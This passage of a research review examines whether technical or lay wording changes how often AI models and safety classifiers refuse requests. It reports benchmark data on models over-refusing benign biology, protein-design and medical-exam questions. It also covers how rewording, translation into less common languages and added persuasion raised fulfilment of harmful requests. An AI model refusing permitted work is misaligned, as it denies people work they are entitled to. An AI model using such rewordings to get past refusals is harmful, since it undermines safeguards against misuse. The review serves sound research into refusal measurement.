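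Leaving out the stock sentences entirely had a larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 39%. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Apparently, a model that has to give a reason for refusing relies more on what the question asks and less on the superficial cues that are enough to set off a stock refusal.

Harmless wording can also set off refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from harmful training requests, leaving, for example, a question about how to legally retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet. They tested the resulting harmless requests on a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been removed. The model refused 3.6% of them before new safety training on a mixture of harmful and general examples, and 71.4% afterward.

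They also rewrote the harmless requests in three steps, each further from the original. A close paraphrase barely reduced refusals, to 70.6%. Removing some details reduced them to 64.3%, and a much more general version to 45.4%. Since the paraphrase changed the wording but kept the content, the model seems to have learned to refuse whole situations as well as individual words. Switching to technical vocabulary might therefore make little difference to whether a model answers a dual-use request, because the situation is the same.

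### Classifiers trained from written rules

A keyword list blocks any text that contains a listed term. If the list included "venom", it would block a question about how snake venom led to the drug captopril. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) instead describes a classifier trained on labelled examples of permitted and restricted content, which are created using written rules. The classifier can take the whole request into account, so it could allow the captopril question and still block a dangerous request that never mentions venom. According to the paper, listing permitted content in the rules helps limit over-refusal.

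A classifier of this kind can still learn a shortcut, because it learns the rules only from examples. Suppose that 100 training examples mention venom and 90 are restricted. A classifier that restricted every example containing that word would be right on 90 of them, so training would encourage it to rely on the word. If the developers added 80 permitted examples that mention venom, there would be 90 of each kind. The word alone would then not help predict the label, and the classifier would have to use the rest of the sentence.

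*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies this remedy systematically. Its rules divide content into 2,940 subcategories. The developers generated harmless counterparts for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changing the intent. The smaller of its two classifiers wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts across seven tests and missed 9.5% of unsafe ones. Xue and colleagues got a similar benefit when training a model to refuse. They replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the harmful training requests, and refusals of OR-Bench's hardest safe prompts fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. But the share of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

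*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) found that training a classifier on explanations as well as verdicts usually produced fewer false alarms on XSTest than training it on verdicts alone. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a language model reads the full rules each time it judges a conversation, instead of learning from examples. The rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines, because each rule settles a borderline case that a simple label would leave open.

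Recent classifiers have become much better at handling alarming words in harmless sentences. Arbiter, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. A later classifier, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.0%, or about 10 of 250. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier still flagged harmless figurative uses of "punish" and "burn it down", although the paper attributes some of the classifier's other apparent errors to debatable labels in the test.

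These results come from short, everyday questions, and they don't show how the classifiers that screen biology requests at Anthropic or OpenAI treat specialist language. Training pairs that keep the vocabulary and change the intent teach a classifier that an alarming word can be harmless. To learn that a lay question and an expert question can be the same request, it would need pairs that keep the intent and change the vocabulary. Without them, it could handle a word like "kill" well and still react to specialist language, as the rival to premise 2 predicts.

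## Whether technical wording makes refusal less likely

Premise 2 of the keyword argument is that lay wording of a dual-use request contains more trigger words than expert wording. If so, a model should refuse a request less often when it is reworded in technical terms. Several older models refused clearly less often after such rewording. The effect looks smaller in recent commercial systems, and the best evidence for the effect comes from outside chemistry and biology.

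### The original SORRY-Bench result

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, phrased the test's 440 unsafe requests as plain commands, ten for each of 44 topics, and then paraphrased each one in 20 ways, one of which used technical terms. Their judge, a small language model that they trained on human labels, still counts a response as fulfilment when it opens with an apology or a warning, as long as substantial help follows. Eight models received the reworded requests. The changes are in percentage points:

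| Model | Fulfilment rate, original wording | Change with technical terms | Change with slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +12 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 | −4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 | −4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 | +5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +9 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 | 0 |

The judge classifies any response that does not fulfil the request as a refusal. If the original commands count as lay wording, the models' wording gaps therefore ranged from +8 to +19 points and averaged 13.5.

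The test included six writing styles: technical terms, slang, questions, uncommon dialects, role play and misspellings. Only technical terms raised fulfilment in every model. Slang is a useful comparison because, like lay wording, it is everyday language, though most lay questions are closer to neutral English. Slang raised fulfilment by only about 1 point on average, and all eight models fulfilled more requests in technical terms than in slang. This pattern would not appear if the models were more likely to fulfil any request with unusual wording.

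Each model gave only one response to each request, but sampling noise is unlikely to account for the rises. The smallest, OpenChat's 8 points, is about 2.7 standard errors from zero even when the calculation ignores the pairing. All eight models received the same paraphrases, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the paraphrasing made the requests milder, it would have raised fulfilment in all of them.

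The set also covers topics outside science, including harassment, fraud and legal advice. Most of the 56 models in the main test gave legal advice freely. The rises are totals over all 44 topics, so they don't show what happened to the few requests that involve chemistry or biology. The set contains no harmless requests, so Youden's J can't be calculated for each wording. The eight models are also old, and the most capable is a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

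### The same test on newer systems

Latif and colleagues ran all 20 of SORRY-Bench's rewordings on 17 model configurations, including three recent commercial systems. They used SORRY-Bench's own judge and averaged the results for the six writing styles:

| Model | Original wording | Average of six writing styles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | +1.7 |
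| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | +11.0 |

The commercial systems' rates barely changed, while the small open models' rates changed by about 5 to 11 points. On the same measure in 2024, GPT-4o's average was 9.5 points above its original rate.

These averages combine technical terms with five other writing styles, but the GPT-5.5 results still limit how large the effect of technical terms alone could be. Slang produced that model's highest fulfilment rate of all 20 rewordings, 26.1%, which was 9.0 points above the original wording, so technical terms raised fulfilment by at most 9.0 points. The other five styles, including technical terms, averaged 17.9%, less than a point above the original. In GPT-4o, technical terms had raised fulfilment by 7 points more than slang did.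 If slang represents lay wording, technical terms made GPT-5.5 no more likely to fulfil a request than lay wording did, and possibly less likely.

The results for the Claude models are harder to interpret because, in an average, a large rise in one style can be offset by falls in others. In 2024, technical terms raised Gemma 7B's fulfilment rate by 17 points, but its average across the six styles rose by only about 3. If technical terms raised Opus 4.8's rate by 19 points, as they did GPT-4o's, the other five styles must have lowered it by more than 3 points on average. That is possible, although none of the six styles lowered GPT-4o's rate.

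Latif and colleagues also warn that the rates for the original and reworded requests may not have been measured with the same settings for generating and judging responses. A mismatch could account for differences of a point or two, and the differences for the commercial systems are only about that large.

In the same audit, recent systems seem to differ more in how they react to arguments than to style. Across the five rewordings that add persuasion to the request, Opus 4.8's average fulfilment rate was 47.9%, about twice its original rate, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 17.0%. An expert who explains the reason for a question might therefore get more from some systems, but because of the explanation rather than the vocabulary.

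### Tests in chemistry and biology

In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) made an early attempt to find keywords that make models refuse scientific questions. They wrote 512 prompts, 86% of them about controlled substances and the rest about industrial hazards and plastic recycling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and an open Mistral model none.

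Noever and McKee studied the effect of wording by changing only the instruction verb in a question, for example from "explain" to "elucidate". They gave the Mistral model one, three or five such versions at once, and the consistency of its responses fell from 85% with one version to 65% with five. The number of versions changed along with the wording, so the fall can't be attributed to the verbs alone. The prompts also referred to every substance by name, never by a formula or other structural notation, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic names. It does show how far refusal rates differed between companies on the same questions.

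A larger benchmark does use technical names. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SOSBENCH*, collected hazardous terms from regulations in six fields, including chemistry and biology. They looked up alternative forms of each term in scientific databases, such as synonyms, abbreviations, formulas and trade names, and had a language model build harmful requests around them. The final set has 500 requests per field. A second model judged whether each response broke a usage policy:

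| Model | Violations in biology | Violations in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% |

Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-4.1's violation rate can be as low as zero on AdvBench, an older set of general harmful instructions, but reaches 50.3% across their six fields. Technical language may not explain the difference, because the two sets also differ in subject, task and judge.

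The researchers' selection of the new requests also raises the rates above what a random sample of technical requests would give. They dropped a term if none of three small, weakly protected models gave a harmful answer to any request about it, and their sampling favoured requests that had already drawn harmful answers.

Not all the requests are technical, either. A language model rated 28.0% of them as easy to understand because they name the hazard in plain language, 62.2% as medium, and 9.8% as needing professional knowledge. Comparing violation rates between these levels would be informative, but it could not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the substance, because the plain and technical requests are not rewordings of each other.

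Low violation rates are more useful than high ones because they limit how large the effect of wording can be. Even if GPT-5 had given no harmful answers to plain versions of the same requests, technical wording could have raised its violation rate by at most 10.8 percentage points in biology and 12.2 in chemistry. This limit applies to harmful answers, not refusals, because a model can also respond safely without refusing. DeepSeek-R1's rates leave room for an effect of more than 80 points, so they provide almost no limit.

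### Fewer trigger words

At least four things could have produced the rise reported in SORRY-Bench. The technical versions may contain fewer trigger words, the models may not recognise what a technical name refers to, their refusal training may have included few technical examples, or the rewriting may have changed the requests. Only the trigger-word explanation is the same as premise 2.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced one alarming word in a harmful prompt without changing the meaning, refusals fell by 1 to 11 points. A full technical rewrite can replace several such words, so a rise in compliance of 8 to 19 points is not surprising.

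But the other writing styles count against a simple version of this explanation. Slang also replaces standard words, and misspelling distorts them, so both should have lowered refusals if the models were reacting to particular strings of letters. Misspellings raised fulfilment by only about 3 points on average, and slang by about 1. Perhaps the models recognised the misspelt words anyway, and the slang had alarming associations of its own. Trigger words can explain the rise under technical wording only if technical terms carry fewer alarming associations than both the standard words and their slang equivalents, which is plausible but which SORRY-Bench doesn't measure.

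### Recognising a substance by its systematic name

A model might answer a question about a dangerous substance because it fails to identify the substance. Systematic names can be obscure. For example, the systematic name for the malaria drug quinine is (R)-(6-methoxyquinolin-4-yl)((2S,4S,8R)-8-vinylquinuclidin-2-yl)methanol.

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested how much a model's knowledge depends on the name. They took 896 approved drugs and asked seven open models the same questions about each one under its common name, its systematic name and its SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that encodes a molecule's structure. These are the lowest and highest accuracies among the seven models:

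| Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES string |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 22.5–43.5% | 0.1–9.5% | 0.9–3.7% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 57.9–76.7% | 60.8–93.2% | 80.1–94.6% |

The models could rarely identify what a drug treats from its systematic name. But every model was better at detecting a benzene ring from the systematic name than from the common one, because the systematic name describes the structure. The models could therefore read systematic names, but they could retrieve much of their information about the drugs only from the common names.

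The chemistry model ChemDFM-v2.0-14B picked the right common name for 576 SMILES strings in three separate two-way choices. Even so, it could say what the drug treats for only 4.0% of those molecules when given the SMILES string, compared with 42.7% when given the name. In another experiment, researchers replaced part of a model's internal state during a SMILES question with the state from the same question asked by name. This closed at least 76% of the gap in the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A state taken from a question about a different drug made the correct answer less likely.

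People also usually associate a substance's common name with whether it is dangerous or restricted. If models handle this information as they handle facts about drugs, a model could have learned that a substance is dangerous and still fail to connect this with the systematic name. However, Saadi and Wang did not test refusals, and their models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and are older than today's leading systems.

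Newer models handle chemical names better. According to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier models scored close to zero at writing systematic names from SMILES strings. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, correctly named about 80% of simple benzene-based molecules at its medium and high effort settings, but only about 33% at its low setting. In *ChemInsight* (2026), models converted common names into systematic ones with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy. Writing an exact systematic name is probably harder than recognising one, so these figures may understate how often a model could identify the compound a chemist asked about.

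Jiang and colleagues looked for a related problem, in which a model gives a harmless response only because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful one. They asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. By this test, missing knowledge explained only 2.5% to 9.4% of the harmless responses, depending on the model. Self-reports like these are not very reliable. When Saadi and Wang paired a SMILES string with the name of a similar but different molecule, their models rejected the pairing only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time.

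Failure to recognise chemical names is a poor explanation for the SORRY-Bench result. Most of that test's topics, such as fraud and harassment, have nothing to do with chemicals. Its judge also counts a response as fulfilment only if it gives substantial help, which a model that doesn't recognise a substance will usually have difficulty providing. In chemistry, poor recognition might lower refusals while making the answers worse, which is a good reason to measure answer quality as well as the number of refusals.

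The explanation is more plausible for a safety classifier, which may be smaller than the model it protects and know less chemistry, so it could miss a name that the main model understands. Adding the common name to a request before screening it might help. In Saadi and Wang's experiments, giving a model the common name alongside the SMILES string recovered 91.8% to 99.4% of the accuracy lost in identifying what a drug treats.

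### Gaps in refusal training

A model learns technical language from a large body of scientific text but learns refusal from a much smaller set of examples. If those examples are mostly in everyday English, the model may interpret a technical request correctly without having learned to refuse it.

In a parallel case, Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and fulfilment rose by 20 to 60 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two Llama 3 models and Gemma. French and Chinese versions raised it by 2 to 15 points in seven of the eight models. Those first four models were apparently better at following instructions in the less common languages than at recognising which to refuse, which would be expected if refusal training had covered those languages poorly.

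GPT-4o was the exception, with changes of no more than 4 points in any of the five languages. Yet it had the largest rise of the eight models with technical terms. Training that keeps refusals steady across one kind of variation, such as language, may therefore not do so for another, such as technical wording.

The *SOSBENCH* results suggest that the scientific field also matters. GPT-5's violation rate was 41.8% in pharmacology, more than three times its rate in chemistry, although Jiang and colleagues built both sets of requests from technical names. They attribute such differences to weaker safety training in fields that earlier benchmarks covered less. The fields also differ in the kinds of harm involved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

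However, models can sometimes refuse harmful requests written in styles they weren't trained on. Latif and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, extra safety training on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. Its fulfilment rate on SORRY-Bench's original requests fell from 38.5% to 19.0%, and its average over the six writing styles after training was 17.6%. The training evidently carried over to wordings well beyond those 30 requests. This is one training run on one model, and the researchers flag an unexplained inconsistency in the slang result, but it suggests that a developer may not need many technical examples to close most of the gap.

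### Rewrites that change the request

Putting a request into technical language can also make it milder. A request for instructions may become closer to a request for an explanation, which a model would be right to answer more often. The extra detail that often comes with technical wording has the opposite effect. The rise in SORRY-Bench could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of wording alone.

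Zhang and colleagues' word replacements had only about half as much effect on harmful prompts, or less, when the request stayed the same. If changes in meaning inflated the SORRY-Bench result to a similar extent, half or more of the 8-to-19-point rise could disappear. That is only a guess, because replacing one word and paraphrasing a whole prompt can introduce different errors.

For chemistry, a more decisive test would change only the substance's name in the request. Researchers could first use harmless questions to check that the model knows both names refer to the same substance. If the model still refused less often under the systematic name, neither a changed request nor a failure to recognize the substance could easily explain the difference. The remaining explanations would be trigger words and gaps in refusal training. To help separate these, researchers could train the model to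 refuse a few technically worded requests, then test it on substances that the training had not mentioned.

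## Whether technical wording makes refusal more likely

An alternative to premise 2 is that technical terms themselves trigger refusals, so the people refused are experts. This explanation is most plausible in biology, where a classifier's training examples of weapons research probably contain many organism names and laboratory terms.

A classifier that treats technical terms as a sign of danger could wrongly block many legitimate questions in specialist language. In a hypothetical case, a company receives 10,000 biology requests and wants to block 100 of them. Technical terms appear in 80 of those 100 and in 495 of the other 9,900. Blocking every request with technical terms would catch 80% of the dangerous requests and only 5% of the harmless ones, but 495 of the 575 blocked requests (86%) would be legitimate. Every harmless question in everyday words would get through. Real classifiers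 are less crude, but they could learn a similar shortcut.

### Protein-design requests in specialist language

Weidener and colleagues measured how often models refuse requests that only a specialist would write. They used 141 protein-design prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a benign human protein, a borderline protein and a dual-use protein. The borderline proteins come from organisms that require the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. One benign prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a receptor on human cells that several cancer drugs target. In May 2026 the researchers gave every prompt to 19 models, five times each.

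Strict refusal rates (direct plus indirect refusals) ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the benign prompts alone they ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Seven of the models illustrate the spread. J is Youden's index, with dual-use prompts in place of hazardous ones:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
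| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Expert wording does not guarantee an answer. Six of the 19 models refused about a third or more of the benign prompts, while the other 13 refused 6% or less. Opus 4.7 refused three out of four requests about ordinary human proteins, although all the requests were written in fluent technical English.

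The test has no lay versions of its requests to compare against, so it can't show whether the technical English caused the refusals. Opus 4.7 might have refused just as often if someone had asked in everyday words for a protein that sticks to a certain receptor.

Some results suggest that technical vocabulary is not enough to trigger a refusal. Grok 4.20 answered nearly all the benign prompts and refused most of the dual-use ones, although both sets use the same specialist language. The four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. Before the test, the researchers had ranked the eight kinds of task by how directly a person could act on the answer. That ranking almost perfectly matched the order of Anthropic's refusal rates on benign prompts (rank correlation 0.976). Since all the prompts use expert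 wording, register can't explain the difference between tasks, although terms specific to each task might.

Organism names alone did not determine whether models refused. On borderline prompts, Anthropic's models refused every request in seven of the eight task categories but only 35.0% of requests to write analysis code, even though these involved the same class of pathogens. By contrast, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of code-writing requests and 57% of structure-prediction requests across all three risk levels. If certain terms trigger refusals, those terms differ between Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5.

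The researchers checked that no technical keyword appeared at only one risk level, but the proteins' names and descriptions still differ. In the paper's sample triple, the dual-use prompt labels its protein as a toxin and a select agent. Averaged over all the models, refusals rose from 20.0% on benign prompts to 41.8% on dual-use ones, and some of that rise could be a reaction to such labels rather than to the risk. The sample prompts also have small wording differences unrelated to the protein, such as "protocol" in one and "methodology" in another.

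Two versions of a model can respond differently to the same wording. Given identical prompts, Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign ones, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals did not improve detection.

A model may refuse few expert requests simply because it refuses few requests of any kind. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts on the same kinds of task. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, so they probably answer specialists because they answer almost everyone, not because of the expert wording. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and all four of Anthropic's, refused all 75, so for at least those seven, technical language did not disguise an explicit harmful purpose.

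Every prompt in the main test came with a standing instruction that introduced the model as a "computational biology research assistant", so the setting was already professional. The researchers considered adding that the model had deep expertise in protein engineering and biosafety, but decided against it because it might make models more permissive. In their smaller test of alternative instructions, refusal rates moved by at least 26.7 points for three models, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro. All three had refused less than 0.5% of prompts in the main test, so at least one instruction must have raised each model's refusal rate to 26.7% or more. The register of the question might matter to these models too. The alternative instructions barely affected Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's filters could still react to terms in the question.

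### Routine research and hidden hazards

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, come closer to endorsing the rival hypothesis. They tested agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using software tools and data files. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble research but hide a biosecurity hazard. One routine task is to propose peptides (short chains of amino acids) that would bind a cobra venom toxin, as a team developing an antivenom might. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

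Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. The rate was higher for routine tasks than for hazardous ones in nearly every combination, which would make Youden's J negative. The difference grew with the level of laboratory containment the task would require, at least over the three lower levels.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the surface language of a request rather than the underlying biology. The routine tasks contained many terms, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", that could set off a filter. Refusal rates on the two sets of tasks also had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations, which the researchers take as a sign that the surface text triggers refusals in both sets.

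The correlation is weak evidence for that. If some companies are stricter about biology than others, their models will refuse more tasks of both kinds, whatever cue the models use. OR-Bench found almost the same correlation, 0.89, between refusals of toxic and safe prompts on general topics. The 16 combinations also include only ten models from four companies, and half use a Claude model.

The higher refusal rate on routine tasks has another possible explanation. The writers deliberately hid the hazards, so even a system that read the request carefully could miss them. A routine task that contains the word "pathogen" is also usually about a pathogen, so a filter that ignored vocabulary and judged only the subject might refuse it as well. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks with a dual-use character, and they say that an ideal agent might refuse some of them for that reason.

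The study gives firmer evidence about where refusals happen, which is mostly in the provider's filter. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could respond. The model itself refused another 4%, or about one in fifteen of the tasks that reached it. These results are consistent with premise 2 holding for trained refusals and its rival holding for filters, but they don't confirm this, because the filter could be reacting to the subject rather than the wording.

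In a second version of the test, the researchers asked agents to judge whether to accept each task instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the tasks with hidden hazards, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues call these figures preliminary because the filters let so few tasks through, but they hope that reasoning about the biology will eventually replace screening by words. In one combination, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20%, so a model told to look for danger may also reject more legitimate work.

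### Medical exam questions

Refusals of specialist language are not limited to laboratory work. In July 2026, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reported how Fable 5 handled standard medical questions, most of which GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models answered without difficulty. The paper's discussion counts five benchmarks with substantial refusals, but its results list six:

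| Benchmark | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 8.0% |

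On the four text benchmarks, the other three models refused at most 0.4% of questions. Question difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with Fable 5, because all three models correctly answered 83.3% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

Preclinical questions, which cover basic science, made up 92.3% of the MedQA refusals but only 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. This implies a refusal rate of about 30% on preclinical questions and 3% on clinical ones. Preclinical questions contain more terms from molecular biology, which could explain the difference, but they also ask about different things. Many of the refused questions in the image section of MedXpertQA were written as patient cases but were about how an antibody or a receptor works. They were refused despite their clinical style, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the style.

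The RareBench experiment comes closest to a matched comparison of technical and plain wording. The original prompt described the model as a decision-support system helping a specialist physician and introduced the symptoms as "phenotype features". Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. The researchers then resubmitted the refused cases with a plainer prompt, which said only that a patient had these clinical features and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again and answered 104.

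The formula for paired questions gives an approximate wording gap, treating the plainer prompt as lay wording. The number of cases refused only in the professional version, *c*, is 104. The number refused only in the plainer version, *b*, can't be more than seven, because only seven cases escaped refusal the first time. The gap therefore lies between

(0 − 104) / 1,122 = −9.3 points and (7 − 104) / 1,122 = −8.6 points

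The rival hypothesis predicts a negative gap. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the original prompt was answered so rarely that repeating it would probably have produced only a handful of new answers. But the plainer prompt also removed the professional role, and both versions used the same medical names for the symptoms. The result is therefore better evidence about the framing of a request than about its vocabulary, and nine in ten cases were refused either way.

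The effect of the plainer prompt also depended heavily on the disease. The paper gives refusal rates for four groups of cases, ranging from 48.8% of 82 cases to 99.7% of 624. It attributes these rates to the original prompt, but together they come to exactly 1,011 refusals, so they almost certainly describe the plainer one. If so, the plainer prompt produced 42 answers in the group with the lowest refusal rate, nearly all about autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in adults, but only two in the group with the highest, which consists mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. Plainer wording seems to have helped in borderline cases, and hardly at all in cases well within what the system would block.

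The researchers could not determine what caused the refusals. Each figure comes from a single run through Anthropic's API, where none of the 1,945 refused questions showed any sign of a fallback to another model. RareBench's cases and the licensing exam also fall well outside the target Anthropic had described for its biology safeguards, although the company later acknowledged that they were far broader at launch than it wanted.

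### Anthropic's biology safeguards on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards also covered certain chemistry requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they were this strict because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Using a very broad classifier let Anthropic release the model for other uses immediately, rather than delay the whole release for weeks or months while it refined the biology rules.

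Anthropic announced a revised classifier on 7 August. Its staff had rewritten the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give healthcare professionals more support with clinical work. It still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Nobody appears to have repeated the medical exam study since the revision, so the study's refusal rates are for the earlier version.

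When Fable 5.1 was released in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. This probably refers to the August improvement, not a second one of the same size. On its help page for both versions, Anthropic adds drug design to the subjects that trigger a fallback and advises against using either for professional biology research.

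The latest change came in November 2026 with Fable 5.2, which blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, again by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic says this did not make the safeguards less robust. If the August and November figures are comparable, and Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as the revised Fable 5, then about 9% of the original blocks remain (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the classifiers still stop most biology research tasks and pass them to Opus 5.

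Those research tasks are blocked by design, not for lack of ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which life scientists can use after verification, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. For protein design, Anthropic published only a Mythos score.

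### How a rule about topics can favour lay users

Anthropic describes its rules as covering subjects and uses, not vocabulary. The rules can still favour lay users, because lay people and specialists tend to ask about different things. For example, Fable 5 now answers questions about everyday health, such as a patient asking what a blood test means, but not questions about molecular design, such as a scientist asking how to redesign an enzyme.

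A large fall in fallbacks may therefore help specialists very little. Suppose that, in a hypothetical day, 1,000 biology requests trigger a fallback, 900 of them everyday health or study questions and 100 of them research questions. If a new classifier lets through 850 of the everyday questions but none of the research ones, fallbacks fall by 85% and researchers gain nothing. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by type of user, so it isn't possible to tell from its figure how much specialists benefited.

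Specialists and lay users make different requests, so a difference in their overall refusal rates is not a wording gap. A classifier that judged topics perfectly would treat a lay question and its expert equivalent alike, and the wording gap would be zero even if specialists were refused far more often overall. High refusal rates among researchers are therefore poor evidence that technical wording makes refusal more likely, unless someone has matched the requests by content.

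However, a real classifier has to infer the topic from the words, so a rule meant to restrict certain topics can end up restricting technical language. "Why does chocolate make dogs ill?" and "What is the mechanism of theobromine toxicosis in *Canis familiaris*?" call for the same explanation, but the first sounds like a pet owner's question and the second uses the language of toxicology. A classifier that has learned to associate research language with restricted topics could allow the first and block the second. None of these studies tested such pairs on Fable 5, so whether this happens is unknown.

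Specialists may also trigger a classifier through text they didn't type. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A biologist could ask in plain English for a summary of an attached paper and still trigger a fallback to another model because the paper is full of technical terms. A test of short, typed questions would miss this effect, and rewording the question wouldn't remove it.

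The rival explanation may also apply only to a few cautious systems, since SecureBio found that most models rarely refuse harmless biology questions. A direct test on those systems would compare expert and lay versions of the same questions, on both allowed and restricted subjects. If expert wording raised refusals only on allowed subjects, the classifier would be mistaking specialist language for a restricted topic. If wording made no difference on either kind of subject, the topic rules would be causing the refusals that researchers get, and rewording their questions would not help.

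## Who is refused: lay users or experts

Premise 3 of the keyword argument holds that if lay wording draws more refusals, systems refuse lay people more often than experts who want the same thing. Any such difference between the two groups will be smaller than the difference between the wordings, because nobody uses one register all the time. A cardiologist may type "heart attack" on her phone, and a patient may paste in a paragraph from a hospital letter.

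### From wordings to people

A group's refusal rate is an average over the wordings its members use. If *s* is the share of the group's requests that are in lay wording, then

group's refusal rate = *s* × refusal rate on lay wording + (1 − *s*) × refusal rate on expert wording

Take an invented system that refuses 30% of requests in lay wording and 10% in expert wording. Lay people use lay wording 80% of the time, and experts use it 20% of the time:

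lay people: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

experts: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

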